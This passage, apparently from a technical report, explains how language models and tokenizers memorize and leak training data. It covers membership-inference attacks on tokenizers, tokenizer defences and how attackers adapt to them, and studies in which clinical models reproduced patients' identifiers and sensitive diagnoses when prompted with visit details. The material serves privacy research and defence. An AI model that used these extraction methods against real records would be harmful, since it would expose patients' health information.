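| Her diagnosis, in forty notes | 1 in 100 | 0.90 | 6.5 bits | 1 |
| A standard disclaimer, in every patient's notes | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.02 bits | 2 |

The phone number is the most memorized of the three by gain, even though it has the lowest absolute probability of appearing. The disclaimer is easy to reproduce but reveals almost nothing about her notes.

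Whether a model prints the number on the first attempt also depends on which digits have become more likely. Suppose the first three digits, 960, still have a probability of 0.1 each, and the last three, 142, have risen to 0.8 each. The probability of the whole number is then 0.1³ × 0.8³, or about 1 in 2,000. A model that always prints its most likely token will probably go wrong within the first three digits. But if an attacker already knows that the number begins with 960 and includes those digits in the prompt, the same model will print 142 on the first attempt.

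If the same total gain were spread evenly, each correct digit would have a probability of about 0.28. The other nine digits would share the remaining 0.72, or 0.08 each if they were equally likely. The correct digit would be the most likely one at every step, so the model would print the whole number on the first attempt if it always chose the most likely token. An attacker who sampled at random would still need about 4,500 attempts. A test of exact recall that uses only the most likely tokens can therefore give a different result from one that measures total probability.

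Morris and colleagues found a similar separation between membership and extraction in real models. In some cases, a simple membership test had an F1 score of 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5, while the models reproduced none of the training sequences exactly. When the deduplicated dataset was large enough, models completed training sequences no more often than unseen ones. Morris and colleagues concluded that the remaining completions came from generalization.

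Image generators show the same effect. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) describes two models trained on the same 10,000 small photographs, plus extra images that only one of the two received. A test of the models' internal behaviour detected some extra images that had only a few copies in the training data. No extra image appeared among 100,000 generated pictures until the training data contained about eight copies of it. The paper's explanation is that a model can store an isolated image but give it too little probability for random sampling to produce it.

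Measures of absolute probability also depend on what counts as a match. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured how likely Pythia models were to reproduce emails from the energy company Enron, either exactly or with small differences. Many emails with a 1% to 10% chance of exact reproduction were 2 to 10 times as likely to appear in a nearly exact form. For patient notes, exposure depends on where the differences are. A note that changes "feels well" to "is well" but includes the correct phone number exposes the patient as much as an exact copy would, while an error in one digit of the phone number makes it someone else's.

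### Copies, content and timing

The experiments so far mostly compare texts that differ in many ways besides rarity. In the *Hubble* experiments, researchers instead chose at random how many copies of each extra text to include. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text plus extra material, such as biographies, book passages, chats and test questions. Most of the extra texts appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and all the copies together made up less than 0.1% of the training data.

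Texts with no copies serve as a comparison group. The researchers chose at random which texts to repeat, so the content of the texts cannot explain the differences between groups. The table below gives the AUC of a simple membership test that compared inserted texts with the comparison group in the largest model, which was trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | Biographies | Passages from little-read books |
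|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 0.897 | 0.732 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In this experiment, texts were much harder to detect when they were rare in the corpus. The test could detect almost no trace of a text that appeared once, but it was nearly perfect for texts that appeared 64 times.

Verbatim recall required more copies of a passage than a measurable drop in loss did. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, loss on Wikipedia passages was clearly lower after four copies, but verbatim recall only began to differ after 16. With 16 copies of a biography, attackers who knew most of it could use the same model to infer the missing details with close to 100% accuracy.

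Memorization also varied with the type of content, such as occupations, email addresses and random identification codes, so a model could store one fact from a biography and miss another. Larger models recalled passages from popular books only slightly better than passages from lesser-known ones, and smaller models showed no noticeable difference. The researchers had expected passages from popular books to be easier to memorize, because other texts in the corpus would be more likely to discuss them.

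With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly all tasks than models trained on 100 billion. This suggests that a text's share of the training data matters as well as its number of copies. A phone number that occurs once in a hospital collection of 100 million tokens makes up a thousand times as large a share of the data as it would in 100 billion tokens of web text. The hospital may also train its model on the notes several times, and each pass has some of the effect of another copy. A single copy could therefore be riskier in a hospital's model than the first row of the table suggests, although *Hubble* did not test models fine-tuned on patient records.

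To study timing, the researchers trained several 1-billion-parameter models and inserted the extra texts during only part of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, more of them were extractable than when the same number of copies was spread throughout training. Fine-tuning a general model on a hospital's notes likewise puts all of the sensitive text at the end of training.

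Anna Miller's forty notes probably repeat the same facts in different words, except where doctors have pasted text. The researchers tested this kind of repetition by training models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. Attackers could still recover personal details. When there were many versions of each biography, attackers who knew only a person's name did better against the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases than against the one trained on exact copies. Rewording a fact in each note therefore does not make it rare for the model, even if no sentence occurs twice.

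## Tests of what a published tokenizer reveals about its training data

A tokenizer's vocabulary also comes from text. A rare string becomes an entry only if it appears often in some source, so its presence is evidence about the sources. For example, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* that OpenAI's tokenizers contain the entry "davidjl", which comes from a Reddit user's data. Companies that keep their training data secret often still publish their tokenizers, so that customers can check what they pay per token.

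### The threshold model

Suppose a string must appear at least 100 times in the training text to enter the vocabulary. The surname Millichap appears 40 times in one hospital's notes and 70 times in all other sources combined.

| String | Count in other sources | Count in the hospital's notes | In the vocabulary without the notes? | In the vocabulary with the notes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient | 500,000 | 9,000 | yes | yes |
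| Millichap | 70 | 40 | no | yes (110) |
| A rarer surname | 20 | 40 | no | no (60) |

Only Millichap reveals anything about the hospital. If a string occurs 40 times in the notes, the notes affect whether it becomes a token only if the other sources supply between 60 and 99 occurrences.

An attacker doesn't know these counts, but can estimate their effect by training "shadow" tokenizers on similar text, some with the notes and some without. If Millichap appears in 60% of the vocabularies trained with the notes and 6% of the others, finding it in the published vocabulary multiplies by 10 the odds that the notes were included. Three such strings would multiply the odds by 1,000 if they were independent.

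Jain, Upman and Gowda set out this model in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* and showed that combining the evidence in this way gives the best possible test under the model. They also showed that the most informative strings are rare elsewhere but frequent in the dataset in question. Real tokenizers fit the model only roughly, because strings compete for a fixed number of places and each merge changes the counts of other pairs, as happened to "mill" in the toy corpus. But the model explains why larger vocabularies reveal more. They have a lower threshold, so strings that appear in fewer sources get in.

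### Tests on 4,133 websites

Tong and colleagues were the first to try membership inference on tokenizers. They collected 1,681,296 pages from 4,133 websites, trained tokenizers on a random half of the websites and tried to identify those websites. A classifier that used only the words on each site, without the tokenizer, had an AUC of 0.513, close to guessing, so the two halves did not differ in any obvious way.

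Their best attack trains 96 shadow tokenizers, which took a little over two hours. For each website, it finds entries that appear only in vocabularies trained with the site, or only in those trained without it, then checks which group the target vocabulary resembles more. With a vocabulary of 200,000 entries, the AUC was 0.747 for sites with fewer than 400 pages and 0.882 for sites with 800 to 1,200 pages.

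Comparing the order of merges was no better than guessing, probably because one website among thousands hardly affects which pairs are most common. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that merge order does reveal the overall mix of text. At every step, BPE merges the most frequent pair in the whole mixture, which limits what the mixture can be.

Suppose t + h occurs 30 times per 1,000 characters of prose and 10 times per 1,000 characters of code, while a semicolon followed by a line break occurs 0 and 20 times. If t + h merged first and α is the share of prose, then

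$$30\alpha+10(1-\alpha)\;\ge\;0\cdot\alpha+20(1-\alpha)$$

so at least a quarter of the text was prose. Thousands of merges give thousands of such limits, and Hayase and colleagues find the mixture that violates them least. In tests with five sources, such as books, code and scientific papers, their estimates were typically off by about one percentage point. They estimated that 63% of the text behind GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code. With samples of clinical text, the same method could in principle estimate how much of a tokenizer's training data was clinical, but not whose notes they were.

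### Measuring the use of rare tokens

Jain and colleagues repeated the website test with a measure based on the threshold model. For a dataset D and a tokenizer X, they calculate the share of the dataset's tokens that are rare entries:

$$\text{rm}_K(D;X)=\frac{\text{tokens of } D \text{ found in at most } K \text{ shadow vocabularies}}{\text{all tokens of } D}$$

If the target tokenizer splits a website into a million tokens, and 500 of them appear in at most one shadow vocabulary, then rm₁ is 0.05%. Some sites use more unusual words than others, so the attack subtracts the site's average rm₁ under shadow tokenizers trained without it. The final score also includes the average rarity of all the site's tokens and the rarity of its rarest token.

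The table compares this attack with the best one from Tong and colleagues. The last two columns show the share of member websites each attack found when it wrongly flagged 1% of non-members (TPR at 1% FPR).

| Vocabulary | AUC, rare tokens | AUC, earlier attack | TPR, rare tokens | TPR, earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| 110,000 | 0.788 | 0.718 | 25.6% | 28.8% |
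| 140,000 | 0.816 | 0.736 | 27.0% | 29.7% |
| 170,000 | 0.848 | 0.761 | 32.8% | 32.5% |
| 200,000 | 0.875 | 0.771 | 36.8% | 34.6% |

The new attack has a higher AUC than the earlier one at every size and needs at most 20 shadow tokenizers instead of 96. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, it finds fewer websites unless the vocabulary has at least 170,000 entries. Jain and colleagues explain that the most confident guesses depend on nearly unique tokens, which are scarce in small vocabularies.

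Low false-positive rates matter because an attacker may have many candidates, few of them members. Half of the websites in this experiment were members, so at the largest vocabulary about 97% of the flagged sites would be members. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, about one in four flagged sites would be members.

### Defences and attackers who adapt

Tong and colleagues tested an obvious defence, which is to delete rare vocabulary entries after training the tokenizer. They removed every entry that occurred fewer than 64 times in the training text. At the largest vocabulary size, this lowered the AUC of their best attack from 0.771 to 0.717. It also made the tokenizer slightly less efficient, with about 1% fewer bytes per token on computer code and a smaller drop on the other texts they tried.

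An attacker who knows about a defence can adapt the attack to it. Jain and colleagues tested four defences against such adapted attacks. The results below are for vocabularies of 200,000 entries.

| Defence | Best AUC after the attacker adapts |
|---|---|
| Delete entries distinctive of the training websites | 0.694 |
| Delete entries with fewer than 64 occurrences | 0.761 |
| Delete entries with fewer than 256 occurrences | about 0.591 |
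| Choose merges partly at random | 0.710–0.712 |
| Limit how much each website contributes | 0.725 |

Deleting distinctive entries cut the AUC of the original attack from 0.822 to 0.548, but giving more weight to moderately rare tokens raised it to 0.653. A different attack, based on how well the tokenizer compresses each website, reached 0.694.

The compression attack works because deleting a vocabulary entry changes how the tokenizer splits text. If the developers delete Millichap, for example, the tokenizer splits the surname into smaller pieces, so a website that uses it often takes more tokens to encode. A website that never uses the deleted entries takes the same number as before. The increase can therefore show which websites the developers were trying to hide.

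Choosing merges partly at random hardly weakened the attack, which fits the earlier finding that merge order reveals little about individual websites. Limiting each website's contribution seemed to work with a vocabulary of 12,000 entries, where the AUC was 0.523, but not with one of 200,000. Deleting entries that occurred fewer than 256 times came closest to stopping the attack, but it removed about 115,000 entries, more than half of the vocabulary.

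Jain and colleagues used different attacks on defended and undefended tokenizers, which makes some of the scores look as if a defence made things worse. They combined their measures with fixed weights when attacking undefended tokenizers, but for defended ones they chose new weights using a separate set of websites whose membership they knew. With 80,000 entries, the rare-token attack had an AUC of 0.750 against an undefended tokenizer and 0.823 after the developers deleted entries with fewer than 32 occurrences.

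The deletions probably had little effect at this size. When Tong and colleagues applied the same rule to their own 80,000-entry tokenizer, compression stayed the same on Wikipedia text and changed by less than 0.1% on code. Most of the rise from 0.750 to 0.823 therefore probably comes from the better weights. A fair comparison would tune the weights in both cases, and the attack might then do just as well against the undefended tokenizer.

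### From websites to patients

These experiments test whether a whole website was in the tokenizer's training data, and the attacker needs a copy of the website to run them. Public web pages are easy to copy, but few outsiders have a hospital's notes. The method is more useful to a hospital that suspects a company of training on its notes. Even then, the result would only be evidence about the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's because some developers reuse another company's tokenizer. Tong and colleagues could not check their attacks' results on commercial tokenizers, because the companies do not disclose the training data.

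A single document can still be vulnerable if it repeats a rare string. In another test, Tong and colleagues put an invented string into one document 40 times, and their attacks identified every such document. Patients' notes can contain similar repetition. If doctors copy the sentence about Ruth Millichap driving her sister to clinic into all 40 of Anna Miller's notes, a rare surname occurs 40 times because of one patient.

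Whether 40 occurrences are enough for a string to become a vocabulary entry depends on the size of the corpus and the vocabulary. In a small collection, far fewer may be enough. *Specialised or Generic?* (2025) describes a tokenizer trained on radiology reports that kept whole every word that occurred at least three times. Long numbers are easier to protect, because a tokenizer that always splits numbers into digits cannot have a phone number as an entry.

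The entry "millichap" in a tokenizer's vocabulary would show that the name was frequent in the training text, but not why. It would not reveal a diagnosis or whether Millichap was a patient. The most frequent surnames in a hospital's notes are likely to be those of doctors who sign thousands of notes.

### A public tokenizer or the hospital's own

A tokenizer trained only on public text reveals nothing about a hospital's notes, but it splits clinical terms into more pieces than a medical tokenizer does. In examples from *MedEIR* (2025), a general tokenizer splits "ibuprofen" into four tokens and "gastroesophageal" into seven, while a medical one keeps both whole. More tokens make notes slower and more expensive to process, and the model has to learn what the pieces mean together.

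The tokenizer's effect on accuracy seems to depend on how much other training the model gets. In *Specialised or Generic?*, models without pretraining did best with a tokenizer trained on radiology reports, next best with one trained on public medical papers and worst with a general one. Pretraining generally narrowed the gap, and some models with the public tokenizers came close to those with the radiology tokenizer.

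Hospitals can also train a tokenizer on their notes with differential privacy. Hoory, Feder and colleagues did this with MIMIC-III, a large collection of hospital notes, in *Learning and Evaluating a Differentially Private Pre-trained Language Model* (2021). They divided the notes into passages of 256 words and counted how many passages contained each word. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 200 to each count and dropped every word whose noisy count was below 982.5. The resulting vocabulary had 20,855 entries, compared with 29,157 without the noise.

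The guarantee has an epsilon of about 0.52, but it protects one passage rather than one patient. For forty passages about Anna Miller, epsilon rises to about 21, which allows those passages to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about a billion. In practice the threshold protects her much better, because a surname found only in those forty passages would pass it only if random noise added more than 940 to its count, which has a probability of roughly one in a million.

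Hoory and colleagues then trained models to find diseases, tests and treatments in notes. A model that used the private vocabulary and private training on the notes had an F1 score of 83.7. The score was 86.8 for a model trained on the notes without privacy and 76.3 for one trained only on general text. A model trained on public medical abstracts instead of the notes reached 86.5, so public medical text provided nearly all the benefit, at least on this task.

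A tokenizer trained with differential privacy can give a model higher accuracy than one trained on the same data without it. Ponomareva, Bastings and Vassilvitskii (2022), in *Training Text-to-Text Transformers with Privacy Guarantees*, compared tokenizers for a model trained on web pages. After fine-tuning on standard language tasks, the model's average score was 84.9 with a tokenizer trained on Wikipedia, 88.2 with one trained on the web pages and 89.1 with a differentially private version of the web-page tokenizer. They suggest that the noise added for privacy helped by removing misspellings and other junk from the word list.

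A private tokenizer does little to stop the model itself from memorizing text. In the same study, it only reduced the share of duplicated passages that the model continued word for word from 2.2% to 1.4%. Training the model privately also does not protect the tokenizer. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model trained with differential privacy, but its privacy guarantee does not cover the vocabulary because it uses the same non-private tokenizer as Google's Gemini.

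Another option is to add clinical terms to a public vocabulary. *Building Patient Journeys in Hebrew* (2025) trained a tokenizer on a million medical records and added 2,011 of its entries to an existing Hebrew vocabulary. This encodes the notes in fewer tokens without replacing the whole tokenizer, but anyone can see exactly which entries came from the records by comparing the two vocabularies.

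Most hospitals are better off using a public tokenizer, preferably one trained on medical text if they are building a model from scratch. Hospitals that fine-tune an existing model usually keep its tokenizer. Larger vocabularies may also increase memorization by the model. A hospital that wants to publish its own tokenizer should first check the vocabulary for names, since staff can read through a list of 30,000 entries. Deleting the names may leave a trace showing that the hospital's notes were in the training data, but publishing the tokenizer under the hospital's name already discloses this.

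## Leakage measured in trained models, from web text to patient records

Hospital staff can search a tokenizer's vocabulary for names, but they can't search a model's parameters the same way. To learn what a trained model might reveal about Anna Miller, researchers have to prompt it and compare its output with the training data. They also have to work out how much of that output the model could have produced without being trained on her notes.

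### A baseline from web text

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, measured how often models reproduce contact details from the web. They ran a detection program on the Pile, a public collection of 383 billion tokens that includes web pages, research papers and patents. They checked a sample of the results by hand and kept 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet. They gave six Pythia models, all trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and let the models continue with the most likely tokens.

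The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, while the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The item counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Type | Items | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 214 | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 127 | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| Phone numbers | 142 | 1.4% | 4.2% |

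Even the largest model reproduced only six of the 142 phone numbers. This fits the finding by Luo and colleagues that the text before an email address often reveals most of the address. For US numbers written without a country code, the largest model got the area code right about 20% of the time and the remaining digits right about 3% of the time. A nearby place name may be enough to suggest an area code.

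Subramani and colleagues did not run the same test on a model trained without the items, so the 13.6% is a rate of reproduction rather than of memorization. They also sampled from all detections, so an address that appears on a thousand pages was more likely to enter the sample than one that appears once. The reproduction rate for addresses seen only once could therefore be much lower.

### Early and later tests on clinical notes

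An early test on clinical notes found little leakage. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on the hospital notes in MIMIC-III. The public version of these notes has no patient names, so the researchers inserted invented ones. They then tried to get the model to link each name to the patient's conditions, for example by filling in a blank in a sentence. Their methods did worse than ranking conditions by how common they are, which requires no information about the patient.

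Several factors may explain this result. Names were rare in the notes, so the model had few chances to connect them with conditions. BERT also learns to fill in missing words rather than continue a text, and a test in which it generated text was inconclusive. Lehman and colleagues cautioned that models that generate text one token at a time might behave differently, and that the choice of tokenizer might matter.

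Later experiments with such models found much more leakage. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and a medical version called Med-LLaMA3, to diagnose patients. The training data were 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, with identifiers left in. Fine-tuning made the models more useful. For example, Llama 3's first suggested diagnosis was correct for 54.8% of test patients, up from 48.6%.

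To measure memorization, each model was given the opening of a training record, and its continuation was checked for at least 30 consecutive tokens in common with the original. The table shows the share of records that had such a match.

| Length of the opening | Llama 3, before fine-tuning | Llama 3, after | Med-LLaMA3, before | Med-LLaMA3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
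| 200 tokens | 0.7% | 17.3% | 1.0% | 22.3% |
| 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% | 8.8% | 30.5% |

Even models that had never trained on the records matched 7% to 9% of them when given a long opening, perhaps because some of the text was predictable or repeated the prompt. The increase in matches after fine-tuning is therefore a better measure of what the models learned from the records. With 500 tokens, the increase was about 21 percentage points for Llama 3 and 22 for Med-LLaMA3.

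Li and colleagues also looked for identifiers in the output for all 10,000 training records. Using a detection program and then a manual check against the records, they found that the fine-tuned Llama 3 had reproduced 3,192 identifiers, of which 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. The names may include those of doctors, since the study counted identifiers of clinicians as well as patients. There is no equivalent count for Llama 3 before fine-tuning, so some of the dates and ages could be guesses or repetitions of the prompt.

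They then read 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the original records and found 98 other sensitive details, such as alcohol use, unusual laboratory findings and the fact that a daughter had given the medical history. Anna Miller's sister driving her to clinic is a detail of this kind. They also found 30 identifiers that the detection program had missed, but 23 of these were the patient's gender, which HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule allows in a de-identified record. The other seven were dates, ages or locations.

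### From public facts to an appointment reminder

A test that prompts a model with the opening of a record assumes that the attacker already has part of it. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested what attackers could learn with less. They continued training Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients, an average of 14 notes each. The notes came from 192 small family practices in the United States and contained about a billion tokens. Training covered the full set of notes three times.

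Every patient in the training data had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), bipolar disorder, HIV or an abortion. Ronaghi and colleagues chose these patients because a leak would harm them most. They then imagined six attackers, each with different information about a patient:

1. Public facts: age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children.
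2. The same facts and the patient's name.
3. The same again, plus part of the patient's medication list.
4. The details of the latest visit: the patient's name and birth date, the date of the visit, the name of the doctor or other provider, and the location of the practice.
5. The visit details and the main complaint from the note.
6. The visit details, the main complaint and the history of the illness.

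For each attacker, the model generated notes for 1,200 patient cases. When the attacker had only public facts, an average of 4.8% of each generated note matched the patient's real notes in runs of at least 30 tokens. When the attacker had the visit details, complaint and history, the average was 85.6%. The largest increase was from the attacker with a medication list to the attacker with the visit details, who had no clinical information.

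The model also revealed more than the latest visit. When prompted with the visit details, it copied some text in 95.9% of the notes it generated. Those generated notes drew on an average of 2.8 of the patient's real notes, and 28.7% of the copied passages combined text from more than one real note. An attacker with the details of Anna Miller's visit on 14 March 2024 might therefore obtain text from visits in other years.

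Such details are easy to get. They appear in appointment reminders, and a relative, another patient of the practice or someone in billing might know them. Each detail is not necessarily unique, because a doctor sees many patients in a day and a patient may see the same doctor for years. But together they point to one patient's notes, just as birth date, postcode area and occupation can identify one person in a population.

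In these notes, the visit details came just before the clinical part, so the prompt with those details closely resembled the start of a real training note that the model only had to continue. The prompts with public facts listed background information, followed by the words "patient note:". Some of the increase could therefore come from the prompt's format rather than its information. Giving the model public facts in the format of a real note would help separate the two effects.

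The study also doesn't show which visit detail matters most. Adding a name to the public facts had little effect, but Ronaghi and colleagues did not remove or change the visit details one at a time. The name and birth date may be enough, or the exact date of the visit may be necessary. They also used only one tokenizer, so the results don't show whether splitting names or dates differently would have reduced the leakage.

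### Patients inside and outside the training data

A model can guess some diagnoses without having memorized anything, for example from a patient's age and sex. To measure this, Ronaghi and colleagues compared patients whose notes were in the training data with similar patients whose notes were not. For each diagnosis they chose 400 patients, half from each group, and matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. About half of each group had the diagnosis.

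This comparison has the same purpose as the counterfactual test but needs only one trained model. Its disadvantage is that it compares different people. For HIV, the patients inside and outside the training data were poorly matched by sex.

OpenAI's GPT-5 read each generated note and judged whether it recorded the patient as having the diagnosis. In a human check of 300 notes, 19 of the model's 51 positive judgments were wrong, and it inferred diagnoses from symptoms too often. A person therefore reviewed every judgment that relied on symptoms alone and reversed 82% of those about generated notes. The results below include these corrections.

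| What the attacker knows | Average AUC for patients in the training data | Difference from patients outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| Public facts and name | 0.568 | 0.020 |
| Public facts, name and medications | 0.593 | 0.024 |
| Visit details | 0.739 | 0.223 |

Public facts gave results close to chance, and the small improvement from a name or medication list was nearly the same for patients the model had never seen. With the visit details, the AUC for patients in the training data was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. These values were 0.29 and 0.32 higher than for patients outside the training data, which is good evidence that the model was using information from the training patients' notes. Adding the complaint and history did not improve the average, even though the model copied more text.

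An AUC of 0.82 can mislead readers about how many patients the model exposed, because Ronaghi and colleagues calculated it only from generated notes that confirmed or denied the diagnosis. For HIV, this was 62 of 200 notes. The published figures imply that the model revealed the HIV status of about 31 of the 91 patients in the training group who had HIV, and revealed an abortion for about 58 of 101.

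The model gave no false HIV diagnoses to the roughly 109 patients without HIV in that group. But nearly half of the group had HIV, compared with about 1% of all patients in the training data. Even if the model falsely diagnosed 1% of patients without HIV, it would give no false diagnoses among 109 of them about a third of the time. At that rate, if an attacker tried 10,000 patients, 100 of them with HIV, the model would correctly diagnose about 34 of the 100 and falsely diagnose about 99 others. Most of the diagnoses would be false, which would harm people in a different way than exposing a true diagnosis.

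### Whether rarer diagnoses leaked more

HIV was the rarest of the six diagnoses and had the second-highest AUC. This might suggest that rare diagnoses are more likely to leak, but the results for the other diagnoses make that less convincing. The last column of the table is again calculated from the published figures.

| Diagnosis | Share of training patients with it | AUC with visit details | Share of patients with it whose diagnosis the model revealed |
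|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 65.7% | 0.67 | about 35% |
| Depression | 48.4% | 0.58 | about 23% |
| Abortion | 7.8% | 0.91 | about 57% |
| Bipolar disorder | 4.3% | 0.78 | about 35% |
| PTSD | 4.3% | 0.68 | about 21% |
| HIV | 1.0% | 0.82 | about 34% |

PTSD doesn't fit the pattern, because it was as rare as bipolar disorder but had about the same AUC as anxiety, which was 15 times as common. Abortion was nearly eight times as common as HIV and leaked more by both measures. In the last column, the model revealed HIV about as often as anxiety.

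The two most common diagnoses did have low AUCs, so rarity may still play some part. However, six diagnoses are too few to establish a trend, and the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval for PTSD, 0.56 to 0.80, overlaps those for bipolar disorder and HIV. How doctors record a diagnosis could matter as much as how rare it is. An abortion may appear as the same line of patient history in every later note, while depression may be worded differently from visit to visit. The study did not test this explanation.

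The percentages also measure how rare each diagnosis is among patients, not how rare it is in the notes.

### Templates and copy-forward

Clinical notes contain two kinds of repetition that affect how much text a model copies. Templates put the same wording into many patients' notes, while copy-forward repeats the same details about one patient. Counting 30-token matches doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

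Ronaghi and colleagues separated template text from text that revealed something about the patient by searching for standard phrases and checking whose notes contained each copied passage. When the prompt was the visit details, 36% of the copied tokens came from templates. In the part of the note that lists symptoms by body system, the share was about 87.5%, mostly from phrases saying the patient did not have symptoms such as chest pain or a cough. The history of the illness and the past medical history mostly contained text that revealed something about the patient.

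They also found that 45% of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. The model could have learned these passages from other patients' notes, so the 85.6% figure overstates what the model memorized about each patient. A comparison with patients outside the training data would have shown by how much, but the study reports one only for diagnoses, not for copied text.

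A passage shared by many patients can still be harmful. A standard sentence saying the patient has diabetes with nerve damage appears in many notes, but if the model generates it after Anna Miller's name, it reads as a statement about her. Conversely, some template text is unique to one patient, such as a line recording exactly when a named doctor last reviewed the allergy list.

Li and colleagues found an even clearer example of harmless copying in a model trained on medical literature. They read 800 passages the model had reproduced and saw the same website disclaimer 192 times.

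Copy-forward is more worrying than templates. Among the passages the model reproduced that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues conclude that copy-forward probably increases memorization. This is plausible, since the *Hubble* experiments showed that extra copies have a large effect, but the percentage alone doesn't prove it. We would also need to know how many of all such passages, including those the model didn't reproduce, appear in several notes. If that share is also 37.5%, copy-forward made no difference.

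The remaining 62.5% of these passages occurred in only one note, so removing repeated text would not have removed most of them. A detail like Anna Miller's phone number, which is in a single note, may not be safe either. However, the model went through every note three times near the end of training, which makes even single copies riskier.

Three passes may also have been too many. From the first pass to the third, the model's average loss fell from 0.192 to 0.112 on the training notes but rose from 0.409 to 0.447 on other patients' notes. It got worse at predicting new notes, which suggests that it was increasingly learning the details of the training notes. Ronaghi and colleagues tested leakage only after the third pass, so we don't know how much there would have been after the first.

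Excessive training may greatly increase memorization. Li and colleagues tested PMC-LLaMA, a published medical model that its developers had fine-tuned on medical exam questions. When prompted with the start of a question from one of the training sets, it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens 18.2% of the time. A version that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on the same questions did so 3% of the time. They suspect that PMC-LLaMA's developers trained it for too long.

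### Models trained on coded records

Hospitals also store records as sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results. A model can learn to predict the next code, just as a language model predicts the next token. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) developed six tests for such models and tried them on EHRMamba2. They chose this model partly because researchers can access its training data, the de-identified hospital records in MIMIC-IV.

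| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing a record | Give the model nothing, the patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes, and compare the next 100 codes with the real ones | Longer prompts gave closer matches, but the closest were short records of common laboratory tests |
| Revealing a sensitive diagnosis | Remove codes directly related to an infectious disease, substance abuse or mental illness, and check whether the model generates one | AUC of 0.55–0.62 from age alone and 0.72–0.75 from 50 codes |
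| Reading internal representations | Train a classifier to find sensitive diagnoses in the numbers the model computes for each record | AUC of 0.50–0.57 |
| Membership inference | Compare the model's confidence on 10,000 records from the training and test data | No statistically significant difference |
| Changing personal details | Change the patient's age and check whether the model still predicts the diagnosis | Predictions stayed similar at nearby ages in the two main examples |
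| Vulnerable groups | Repeat the tests for patients over 85 and those with a diagnosis or procedure that occurs only once | No memorized cases found for patients over 85, and two rare codes that needed further checks |

The second test is the most similar to the one on family-practice notes, but its AUCs are harder to interpret because the model sometimes made a reasonable inference. For example, it predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell that is often low in people with HIV. It also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts for a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department with a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues treat the alcohol abuse prediction as more suspicious because the prompt contained so little relevant information.

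The fifth test is meant to distinguish inference from memorization. If a prediction appears because the model has memorized a particular patient, changing the patient's age by a few years should make it disappear. The predictions persisted in the main examples, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, which suggests that the model relied on general patterns. The test also detected memorization in an artificial model that Tonekaboni and colleagues had programmed to produce a rare code after a specific opening. Changing the first digit of the opening reduced the frequency of that code from 100% to about 2.4%.

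However, the test would miss memorization if a real model recognized a patient from the other codes in the prompt and ignored the age. A comparison with similar patients outside the training data would have been more convincing, and Tonekaboni and colleagues later used one in the study of family-practice notes.

The results for vulnerable groups are reassuring, but the evidence is weak. Patients over 85 made up about 5% of the data, and the model never predicted a sensitive diagnosis for them often enough to count as a positive result. However, few of them had such diagnoses, so the test had few chances to find a leak. For example, only about 0.6% of those tested with 10 or more codes had a record of substance abuse.

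For patients with a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data, the attacker knew the rare code and the patient's age. The model gave a high probability to a sensitive diagnosis for two codes, one for dependence on sedatives and one for a mild manic episode. These cases don't show that the model revealed anything the attacker didn't know, because the first code already indicates a substance problem and the second a mental illness.

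The model also generally produced rare codes less often than they occurred in its training data. This fits the finding that rare text is usually harder to extract.

EHRMamba2 seems to leak much less than the model trained on family-practice notes, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. One possible reason is that the coded records contained no names, doctors or exact visit dates. Age was the only personal detail the model took as input, so an attacker had nothing like an appointment reminder to help pick out one patient.

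### De-identified notes and chat models

De-identification would remove most of the prompt that worked best against the model trained on family-practice notes. If the training notes contained no names, birth dates or visit dates, an attacker could not use Anna Miller's appointment reminder to make the model continue her note. Ronaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may overestimate the risk for hospitals that de-identify notes before training.

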